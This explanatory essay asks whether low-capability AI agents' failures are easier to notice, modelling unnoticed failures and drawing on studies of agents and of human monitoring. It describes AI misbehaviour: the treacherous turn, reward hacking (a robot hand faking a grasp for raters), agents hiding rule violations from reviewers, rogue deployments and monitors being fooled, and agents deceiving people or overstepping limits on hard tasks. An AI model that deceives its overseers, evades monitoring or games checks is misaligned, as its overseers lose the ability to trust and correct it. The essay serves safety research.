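# Are the failures of weak AI agents easier or harder to notice?

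## What counts as noticing a failure, and what low capability means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, looking things up and sending messages. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, run scheduled jobs and prepare reports. Some of that work contains mistakes, and how soon anyone notices depends a good deal on the kind of mistake.

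In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models the same 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, and ran each model five times on each bug. On one bug, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the same search commands until it reached the limit of 250 steps in all five runs, without editing or submitting anything. On another, the correct fix was to delete about four lines of code that made an unwanted conversion of the user's data. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead added a warning about the conversion and left it in place, and OpenAI's GPT-5 misread the bug report in the same way. Both submitted a presentable patch on every run, but none passed the project's tests. Anyone can see that an agent has stalled, but somebody has to run the right test or read the code to see that a presentable patch is wrong.

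"Easier to notice" can mean that each failure is more likely to be caught, or that fewer failures go unnoticed in total. A weak agent's failures can be easier to spot individually, yet more of them can go unnoticed if it fails often enough. Many people assume that weak agents fail visibly and that only a strong agent can do harm unnoticed, because bad software usually crashes or prints nonsense, and hiding a failure seems to take skill that a weak agent presumably lacks. Even if they are right that each failure is easier to spot, that doesn't establish that fewer go unnoticed in total.

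### Visible failures, silent failures and checkers

Misbehaviour, the broadest term needed here, means any conduct that the user or developer would object to if they saw it. It covers plain error, gaming a test and harmful intent, because these can look the same from the outside.

A failure is visible if it produces a signal, such as a crash, a failed test or an absurd answer, and silent if every routine signal looks normal. An agent doesn't need to be cunning to fail silently. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) catalogues 170 cases in which agents' code passed its tests but contained a security flaw. Often the agent had renamed some variables or added a length check and left the vulnerable call unchanged.

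*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. A malformed character made a request fail, and a logging mistake then stored the error messages where the day's findings should have gone. The language model at the end of the chain, whose job was to find links across those findings, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system delivered the analysis to its user as an ordinary digest, and every test continued to pass.

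A checker is whoever or whatever examines the agent's work, such as a person, a test suite or another AI system. A failure is silent only relative to a particular checker's signals, so the number of silent failures depends on which checker is used. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed automated tests. The patches were all written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, so the result is better evidence of how much a passing test shows than of the limits of the agents.

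Noticing also comes in degrees. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people working with a coding agent whose output contained planted defects that the available checks could not catch. Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in 30 of those they understood what it meant. They repaired 28 defects, two of them by another route. The share of defects noticed is therefore 49% if producing the evidence is enough, but 39% if the defect must be repaired. Recognition seems the most sensible threshold, because evidence doesn't help people who don't understand it.

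Studies of usage logs need a different definition of noticing, because a log holds only what users typed. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call a failure invisible when the user gave no overt sign of a problem. They had an AI annotator classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 79% of the failures it found were invisible. Some of those users probably noticed the failure and left, since the most common pattern was a conversation that ended abruptly without explanation. The 79% figure may well overstate how many failures went unnoticed.

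Attribution is the further step of tracing a harm to the system that caused it and explaining why that system acted as it did. Research on agents mostly tackles the narrower problem of finding the mistake in a transcript. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) asks language models to name the responsible agent and the decisive step by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the system fail. It scores the step and the agent separately, because a guess can name the right agent but the wrong step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a run may contain hundreds of steps, of which one early decision caused the failure, and that tracing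 it by hand is expensive and inconsistent.

A correct answer to that question doesn't establish the cause. The step at which an agent deletes a file may look identical whether the agent misread an instruction or meant to destroy the file. Sometimes no agent is at fault. The longest incident in Wu's record was a backup that failed for 60 days because the operating system denied it access to the disk. Over several weeks, six successive explanations turned out to be wrong. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, and the diagnosis pipeline logged their empty output as normal.

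### Three things people call capability

Capability ordinarily means how well a system can do a given task, and it means little unless we know how difficult the task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, which was about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

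So GPT-5 was both a strong agent and a weak one within a single band of difficulty. Newer models have moved that band much higher (METR warns that its tasks no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours), but it still exists. A strong model is a weak agent when the task is hard enough or the standard is strict enough. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding company Cognition, reports that even the most capable models of the day struggled when Cognition began grading patches on whether a maintainer would accept them. Which models are weak also depends on the task. Claude and GPT-5 both fixed the bug on which Gemini stalled, and did so on all five runs.

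Concealing a failure from a checker is a separate skill that requires some understanding of who is checking and how. None of the silent failures above needed it. Mehta found that the wrong patches a model submitted for the same bug were far more alike than patches for unrelated bugs, which fits a model that misreads the bug the same way each time and competently implements that misreading. Such a patch looks correct because most of it is correct. So even if weak agents cannot hide their failures, those failures may still be hard to notice.

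The remaining ability is knowing when to abstain, which means declining to answer or to submit work instead of giving a wrong result. Abstaining makes visible a failure that would otherwise have been silent. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures how often models guess on factual questions, as a share of the questions they fail to answer correctly. This rate can change without a similar change in accuracy. It was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most accurate model is Claude Fable 5.1, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon guesses least, at 4%. On the previous version, *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest guess rate, at 1%. A model can earn a low rate by declining almost everything, so the result is little evidence of good judgment, but it does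 show that a weak model can abstain instead of guessing.

Coding agents seem worse at leaving code alone when they should. Mehta applied the correct fix to ten of the bugs in advance, so that the right response was to do nothing, and gave the agents the original bug reports. The agents edited the correct code anyway on 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. Only GPT-5 abstained with any frequency, on 40% of its runs. Mehta describes Gemini's failures on the unfixed bugs as honest because it often submitted nothing, but it ran out of steps on most of the bugs for which it never submitted anything. Running out of steps protects the user about as well as a refusal does, but it is not evidence of judgement.

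### Counting the failures nobody notices

Three quantities keep the two readings of "easier to notice" apart. The failure rate *f* is the share of tasks on which the agent fails. The detection rate *d* is the share of those failures that a checker notices. The number of unnoticed failures per task is then

*u* = *f* × (1 − *d*).

In an invented example, a weak agent has *f* = 0.40 and *d* = 0.80, and a strong agent has *f* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.40. In 100 tasks, the weak agent fails 40 times, and the checker notices 32 of the failures and misses 8. The strong agent fails 5 times, and the checker notices 2 and misses 3. The checker is twice as likely to notice any given failure by the weak agent, but the weak agent still leaves nearly three times as many unnoticed. If the checker raises no false alarms, 8 of the 68 pieces of the weak agent's work that pass and reach the user are wrong (12%),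 compared with 3 of 98 for the strong agent (3%).

With subscripts *w* for weak and *s* for strong, and as long as the checker misses some failures of each, the weak agent leaves more failures unnoticed whenever

*f*<sub>w</sub> / *f*<sub>s</sub> > (1 − *d*<sub>s</sub>) / (1 − *d*<sub>w</sub>).

The left side is how many times more often the weak agent fails, and the right side is how many times more likely a failure by the strong agent is to go unnoticed. In the invented example these are 8 and 3. If the strong agent had failed on 20% of tasks instead of 5%, the left side would have been 2, and the strong agent would have left 12 failures unnoticed, more than the weak one. Also, *u* can never exceed *f*, so an agent that fails on 5% of tasks cannot leave more than 5 unnoticed failures per 100, even if nobody checks anything.

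A fall in *f* may itself lower *d*, because people tend to check an automated system less carefully when it usually works (automation complacency).

We can use Mehta's results to calculate how many failures by real agents would go unnoticed if a checker did little more than confirm that a patch arrived. Every failed run with a patch would then count as unnoticed.

| Model | *f* | *d* | Unnoticed failures per 100 runs |
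|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.09 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.60 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.01 | 81 |

The table does not show detection falling steadily as skill rises. Llama 4 was by far the weakest model on these bugs, yet the checker detected almost none of its failures. Gemini failed more often than Claude but had fewer unnoticed failures. These results cover only 50 bugs and one simple agent program, so they can't support strong conclusions, and a checker that ran the tests would catch all of these failures.

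Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old ChatGPT prompts to four newer models, and the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible by their definition. That would mean a much lower *u* with little change in *d*. But no real user saw the new answers, so the "invisible" label depends entirely on an AI annotator's reading of the exchange.

### From unnoticed failures to harm

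Multiplying *u* by the number of tasks and the average harm per unnoticed failure gives a rough total for the harm. Using the same average for both agents can mislead. If each of the strong agent's 3 unnoticed failures does ten times as much harm as each of the weak agent's 8, the strong agent does more harm in total.

A failure usually does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. Someone who spots a wrong figure within the hour only has to correct it, but after a year people may have made decisions based on it. The 22 silent incidents in Wu's record lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

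The number of tasks matters at least as much, and it is the best support for the common assumption. People stop using an agent that is visibly bad. Suppose the owner of the weak agent in the invented example withdraws it after 50 tasks, having seen 16 failures and missed 4. The strong agent's owner has no such reason to withdraw it, so it stays in service for 1,000 tasks and 30 of its failures go unnoticed. Visible failures can therefore limit silent ones even if checkers get no better at finding them. This works only if someone has both the authority and the wish to withdraw the agent.

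### What each kind of evidence can measure

We can reason about which way *f* and *d* ought to move as agents improve, but not how far. In experiments with planted faults, researchers can measure *d* directly because they know where every fault is, but they cannot measure *f* because they set it themselves. Their estimates of *d* also depend heavily on the set-up. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one programming task and 75% in another, and that beginners fixed 17% overall while advanced programmers fixed 57%. In laboratory studies of people monitoring machines, researchers can vary a machine's reliability and observe how *d* changes with *f*.

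Benchmarks with held-out tests, which the agent never sees, measure *f*. Comparing a cruder checker with those tests also gives *u* for that checker, as in the table above. Audits re-examine work that people had already accepted, so they can count past unnoticed failures and often measure how long they lasted. Usage logs cover real people doing real work, but researchers have to guess from a user's silence what the user noticed.

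Incident records are the best source on how long failures take to be discovered and who discovers them. In Wu's system, a person reading the output discovered the failure about 70% of the time, while more than 4,000 automated tests caught almost nothing. The tests' low share is partly due to how the record was compiled, since a fault they caught never became a silent incident. The record also leaves out crashes, which Wu treated as routine, and any failure that nobody has found yet, so *f*, *d* and *u* can't be calculated from records of this kind.

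## Arguments for and against expecting weak agents to fail visibly

People who expect weak agents to fail visibly usually argue that misconduct is difficult to hide. Suppose a company asks an agent for a sales report and tells it to stay out of the customer database, but the agent goes in anyway because the figures are there. To hide this, the agent has to realise that its user would object and that the database logs every visit. It has to alter the log before anyone reads it, without leaving a suspicious gap. It also has to invent another source for the figures and give the same account if asked again later. An agent that can barely write the report will probably make a mistake in one of these steps, and its user will find out while the agent is still too weak to do much damage.

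The argument has four steps:

1. Misbehaviour goes unnoticed only if the agent hides it.
2. Hiding it takes planning, some idea of what the observer will look at, and a story that stays consistent over time.
3. Weak agents lack these abilities.
4. Weak agents' misbehaviour therefore comes to light early.

Steps 2 and 3, which concern deliberate concealment, are fairly plausible, but Step 1 is much more doubtful. An agent that simply misread the instruction about the database won't try to hide what it did, but its user may still never look at the log.

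### The sordid stumble and the treacherous turn

The best-known dispute over this argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while weak and strikes without warning once strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, adds that a weak AI has a motive to cooperate, because programmers have less reason to shut down or alter an AI that seems friendly.

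The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took the opposite view in 2016 in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can handle most of the tasks people can). He argues that an AI will very likely come to hold human values sincerely if it meets three conditions, which are set out in a version of the essay on the website of the think tank IEET. The AI grows from below human intelligence to roughly human level, its teachers convey human values consistently and thoroughly through real interactions with people, and it has little computing power beyond what its tasks require. Goertzel reasons that learning to have human values is much easier than learning to fake them, because a faker must work out what a decent agent would do, as a sincere agent must, and also keep its lies consistent. He compares the sincere learner to people who settle in a foreign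 culture and end up adopting it instead of pretending to.

Goertzel calls the thesis far from proven and says it may apply to some designs better than others. The condition about computing power looks doubtful for current agents, which can reason at length before they act.

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) named this side of the dispute the sordid stumble. They defined it as the claim that an AI without the values people want will show this through its behaviour before it becomes able to deceive them. This goes further than Goertzel's thesis about learning, which predicts what a well-taught AI will want. Someone could accept that thesis and still doubt that people will notice a badly taught AI.

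Baum and colleagues also point out that the dispute considers only the AI, not the people who might catch it. Depending on how hard those people try, a clumsy deceiver may succeed and a skilled one may fail. So even for deliberate deception, weakness alone doesn't determine the detection rate *d*.

Bostrom gives another reason to doubt that weak agents will fail visibly. In his example, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and making money, as everyone intended. Much later, it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, the AI has no plan to conceal and does nothing wrong for its user to notice. This period adds nothing to the failure rate *f*, so even if *d* were perfect, the clean record would be a poor guide to the AI's later behaviour.

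Bostrom largely shares the common assumption that ordinary failures by weak systems are easy to notice. His story of the treacherous turn begins with a driverless truck that crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone that fires at civilians. Investigators trace both to errors of judgement by the AI. As the machines improve, accidents become rarer, and people wrongly conclude that smarter AI is safer. They could only draw that lesson from failures they knew about, so Bostrom has to make the early failures public. The story is therefore not evidence that real failures by weak systems are public.

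The argument of Richard Loosemore, whom Goertzel quotes at length in the IEET essay, does cover ordinary misunderstandings. An AI that put everyone on a dopamine drip when asked to maximise human happiness would have to ignore almost everything it knew about what people mean by happiness. Loosemore thinks an AI so bad at following intentions would have revealed the problem long before, for instance by writing a sonnet when asked to stack two blocks.

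None of Loosemore's premises concerns deception. But the argument assumes that an agent which badly misreads one request also misreads many others. Mehta's results, described earlier, don't fit this assumption well: Claude and GPT-5 misread one bug report on every run but fixed other bugs correctly. Loosemore's argument is strongest against plans as absurd as the dopamine drip, but people would notice those anyway.

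Some safety arguments rely on a model being too weak to hide what it does. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a careful argument of this kind, based on a study early that year of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. It found the agents much better at engineering than at stealth or at modelling an adversary.

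A researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Models of the time wrote out their reasoning when tasks were hard, which gave monitors the equivalent of those notes.

This is decent evidence for steps 2 and 3. But it covers large-scale, deliberate misconduct that the company was actively looking for, so it has no bearing on whether someone would notice a wrong figure in a report. METR also expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The agents were among the strongest in the world at the time and were weak only at hiding.

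### Going unnoticed without hiding

A simulated robot hand from 2017 is the clearest counterexample to step 1. Its developers used the method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which was designed for tasks that people can recognise but can't easily score with a formula, such as a backflip. The agent begins by moving at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to judge. A second program, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that explain those choices. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) then adjusts the agent to get as much predicted reward as it can. These three processes run at the same time, so the person keeps seeing new clips as the agent changes.

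If *R*(A) is the predicted reward added up over clip A, the predictor estimates the chance that the rater prefers A to B as

*P*(A over B) = e<sup>*R*(A)</sup> / (e<sup>*R*(A)</sup> + e<sup>*R*(B)</sup>).

A tie pushes this probability towards one half, and so pushes *R*(A) and *R*(B) together. The agent therefore tends to get the same reward for two clips that look equally good to the rater, whatever happened in them.

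OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered in front of it, which looked like a grasp from where the camera stood. The rater saw a single camera angle and had no good way to judge depth. Hovering in front of an object probably takes less precision than gripping it, so a clumsy agent would come across hovering sooner. Once the rater had approved a few clips of hovering, the reward predictor would have rewarded more of it.

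The agent needed no concept of a camera, a person or a lie, although OpenAI makes such behaviour sound deliberate by describing it as tricking the evaluators. It lacked every ability in step 2, yet the evaluators accepted its failure. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened, so this case shows only that such failures are possible. The developers eventually noticed the problem and solved it by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made the failure visible by helping evaluators judge depth.

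Christiano and colleagues knew that raters could reward only what they saw. They told raters to judge only events they witnessed in the clip. The original robot tasks penalised large turning forces, and the researchers removed that penalty because raters could not see the forces in the clips.

They also report an obvious failure. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. In this test, a program with access to the game's true rewards gave feedback in place of a human rater, and the researchers collected all the feedback at the start of training. The agents later drifted into behaviour that the early feedback didn't cover, so they weren't penalised for it. Human raters who give feedback throughout training can notice and discourage an endless volley, but not the false grasp, which looks right to them. The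 same method can therefore produce either kind of failure in a weak agent, and closer supervision mainly removes the visible kind.

### What happens when people retry or train against a checker

People can get a similar result without any training by rerunning an agent whenever a checker rejects its work. In the earlier invented example, the weak agent attempts each of 100 tasks once. Of its results, 60 are right, 8 are wrong but passed the checker, and the checker rejected the other 32. The user now tells the agent to retry each of those 32 tasks until a result passes.

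If all the tasks are equally hard for the agent, about 12 of the final 100 results will be wrong. If the 40 failures are instead on tasks the agent cannot do at all, each retry produces another wrong answer with a one-in-five chance of passing. After ten attempts, about 36 of those 40 tasks will have a wrong result that passed. The user then sees about 96 successes, of which only 60 are real. Visible failures have fallen from 32 to about 4, while unnoticed failures have risen from 8 to about 36.

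Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study this problem in programming, where the checker is a set of tests. Retrying doesn't make the tests less likely to pass a wrong program, so it can't raise accuracy above a certain ceiling, however much computing power is available. When they took into account the harm from wrong programs that passed (false positives), the best number of attempts was often below ten. They also found that the false-positive problem was worse for weaker models on two sets of programming exercises, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the link between accuracy and false positives on three sets. Retrying is more dangerous with a weak agent in any case, because more of its first attempts fail.

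Training against a checker changes the agent itself. The table below continues the invented example. In the second row, training turns 28 of the 32 failures that the checker can detect into successes and doesn't change the other failures. In the third row, 5 of those 28 instead become false grasps like the robot hand's, which look successful but aren't.

| | *f* | *d* | Unnoticed failures per 100 tasks |
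|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.80 | 8 |
| Training fixes 28 visible failures | 0.12 | 0.33 | 8 |
| Training fixes 23 and disguises 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 13 |

The agent in the second row has improved. Its detection rate *d* fell from 80% to 33% because it stopped making the failures that were easy to spot, and the remaining failures are no harder to spot than before. The fall in *d* alone might suggest that the agent had learned to hide its failures. In the third row, *d* falls only a little further, but unnoticed failures rise by more than half. To tell these outcomes apart, we need a better checker that can count the failures the first checker missed.

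### Errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply similar reasoning to a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They argue that even if the agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of their own), the research could be convincing but badly wrong, and could lead people to release an unsafe successor.

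Failures are harder to notice on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far the results of an honesty test on one model apply to the next. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to avoid the errors that people recognise. Human review then removes more errors of the same kind, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

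Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons these errors may be harder to find than human ones. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They can produce so much work that reviewers rush. Many agents may also share the same model and its blind spots, so ten papers that seem to confirm one another could all rest on one bad assumption. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in a method for doing economic theory with AI. If the system that proposes a proof and the system that checks it both accept the same flawed lemma, the error goes undetected.

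Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about experimental alignment research, because much of it resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has generally progressed, but they credit this more to repeated testing than to the judgement of individual scientists. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment, people may release a dangerous system before any such correction arrives.

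Review lets through the errors that reviewers can't see, but this is less serious for most everyday agent work because later use exposes some of them. If an agent's code miscalculates an invoice, for example, a customer may well complain, and the developers can fix it. This helps less if nobody uses the work in a way that would reveal the fault, or if the fault does a lot of harm first.

This argument doesn't require deception, so it applies to every kind of failure. It is less clear whether it applies more to weak or to strong agents. Only a strong agent can produce an argument too difficult for its reviewers, another concern in the paper. Training on human approval affects weak agents as well, as in the robot hand example, but more of it should remove more of the obvious errors. Since the most capable agents usually get the most training, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of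 their errors. Shared blind spots don't depend on an agent's strength in any obvious way. A weak agent that is cheap to run can produce more work than its reviewers can check just as easily as a strong one can.

On a fixed task, a better agent should make fewer errors, but people also give better agents tasks that are harder both to do and to check. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch, and they expect this to change as tasks become harder to verify. The problem they fear would therefore come partly from how people use capable agents. Some agents already hide rule violations deliberately. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which in some cases meant hiding a violation from an automated reviewer, but it could exclude only the cheating it detected.

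### What the two sides predict

If weak agents fail visibly because they can't hide their failures, *d* should be close to 1 for weak agents and fall as agents get better at planning and at anticipating their observers. Unnoticed failures per task, *u*, should be close to zero for weak agents and rise with capability. For plain errors, these predictions also require weak agents' mistakes to be obvious enough for an ordinary checker to catch. Loosemore's argument is meant to show that they are.

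If failures go unnoticed mainly because checkers have blind spots, *d* could be low even for a very weak agent, particularly where people have trained it or retried its work against the same checker. In that case, *d* should rise sharply when they switch to a checker that wasn't used for the training or retries. On a fixed set of tasks, *u* should usually be higher for the weak agent because it fails much more often, unless the strong agent's failures are so much harder to spot that this outweighs their smaller number.

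Both sides can accept that *d* falls as agents improve, so finding that it does wouldn't decide between them. Measuring how often ordinary checkers catch the plain mistakes of weak agents, and whether *u* rises or falls with capability when the tasks stay the same, would be more informative.

Deliberate misbehaviour should be counted separately from mistakes, because how often an agent attempts it depends on more than skill. METR found that even very capable agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, to finish them or appear to. As agents improve and make fewer mistakes, the total *u* could fall while the part caused by deliberate concealment grows.

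## Experiments on people monitoring machines of differing reliability

Automation complacency could lower the detection rate *d* as agents improve, even if their failures looked the same. Psychologists have studied complacency in experiments since the early 1990s, mostly with simulated aircraft. In a typical experiment, a person does one task by hand while a computer does another and sometimes gets it wrong. The experimenter sets the failure rate *f* by deciding in advance when the computer will fail, then measures *d* by counting how many of those failures the person catches.

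### Watching a machine while doing something else

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for malfunctions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in detail for a group of 24 adults. The pointers on four gauges wavered around the centre of their scales, and 16 times every ten minutes one shifted away from the centre. Usually the computer detected the shift, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the pointer and press a key. If they didn't respond within ten seconds, the program reset the gauge and counted a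 miss.

The computer caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for some people and 9 of every 16 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the system was imperfect and needed supervision, but also to concentrate on steering and fuel.

After the first 40 minutes, people whose computer kept changing in reliability were catching more than 80% of its failures. Those whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer and didn't improve with time. At the end of the last session, the researchers turned the automatic system off for 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then did better, but still not as well as the other group.

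Both groups had the same number of failures to find on average, so rarity can't explain the gap. Parasuraman and colleagues think people form an early opinion of a machine that always performs at the same level and then stop revising that opinion, but keep checking a machine that is erratic.

The level of reliability, however, made no significant difference. People whose computer missed 7 of 16 malfunctions were about as bad at catching those misses as people whose computer missed 2. With only about six people on each schedule, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. But if people really did catch the same share of both machines' failures, three and a half times as many of the worse machine's failures went unnoticed. Even if the better machine's monitors had caught none of its failures, the worse machine's monitors would have had to catch more than 71% of theirs to let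 fewer through.

Other experiments did find that reliability matters. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises one by May and colleagues from 1993, in which people detected more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the same monitoring by hand.

A cockpit instrument that missed one malfunction in eight would be very unreliable, so Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability, again with people who were flying by hand at the same time. They also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. High reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and it was worse on displays that took more thought to read.

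Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a doctoral dissertation on two studies of this design, also reports that people who said they trusted automation more monitored it less well. This method measures *d* crudely, because a single failure gives only one yes-or-no result per person. The measure is hard to improve, because anyone who catches the first failure will be watching for a second.

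In the 1993 experiments, however, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the machine's reliability. The usual explanation is that a manual task draws attention away from the automated one. Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which people who missed failures had looked less at the automated display. Two other teams moved the display to the centre of the screen, but that didn't solve the problem, so people can apparently fail to attend to a display even when it is in front of them.

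Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in steering or fuel management between people whose machines had steady reliability and people whose machines switched in reliability. Neglecting a gauge that is nearly always right may be a sensible use of limited attention, but then the people who neglected it should have done better at these other tasks. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a related result from 40 students, in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at both monitoring and steering. Some of the apparent shift in attention may be a drop in attention overall.

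*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. This matters for AI agents because people usually delegate work to an agent so they can do something else, unlike the participants who had only the gauges to watch.

### When failures are rare

A reliable machine also gives its checker fewer failures to find, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they have no other task. This is called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

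As targets become rarer, screeners miss a larger share of them but a smaller number. For example, a screener might miss 10% of targets when they are common and 40% when they are rare.

| Bags with a target, per 1,000 | Share of targets missed | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 50 |
| 10 | 40% | 4 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 |

If we treat each target as a failure by an agent, *f* falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and *d* from 0.9 to 0.6. Unnoticed failures per task, *u*, fall from 0.05 to 0.004, a factor of 12.5. The starting miss rate of 10% is invented, but the ratio doesn't depend on it, because there are 50 times fewer targets and each is four times as likely to be missed. In the last row, a screener who catches nothing still misses only 10 targets. If people gave the more reliable agent over 12.5 times as much work, though, it would have more unnoticed failures in total.

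The fall in *f* here is enormous. When *f* falls less, a smaller rise in the miss rate is enough to increase *u*. If an agent's failure rate drops from 10% to 5%, for example, *u* rises if the miss rate more than doubles. That seems unlikely, but the evidence is indirect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that a bigger drop in prevalence changed people's behaviour more, roughly in proportion. A small drop should therefore have a small effect. But every comparison was between a prevalence near 50% and a much lower one, usually between 2% and 5%, so none tested a drop from 10% to 5%.

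Caruso and colleagues also separated two possible reasons for the extra misses. People searching for rare targets might become worse at telling them from other things, or they might demand more evidence before reporting one. The second effect was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, and the first was too small to distinguish from zero. The true size of the second effect may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favour striking results. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

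The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was no target, and people come to expect none. Caruso and colleagues point out that immediate feedback is uncommon in real searches, so many laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect.

It isn't obvious which condition an agent's user is in. Nobody marks each piece of the agent's work right or wrong, but a user who accepts the work and hears no complaint may take that as confirmation, even if they missed a failure. They would then think failures are rarer than they are.

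A second checker may not help much. Chen and Howe cite a study in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first, although later results are mixed. Planting known targets is more promising. Many countries already require airports to do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms. In the next experiment, 160 people searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other.

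Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. With planted targets, people looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often, but they didn't look at more items before giving up. Planting known errors in an agent's work should therefore help people find more errors of the same kinds, but it may not help them find kinds nobody anticipated.

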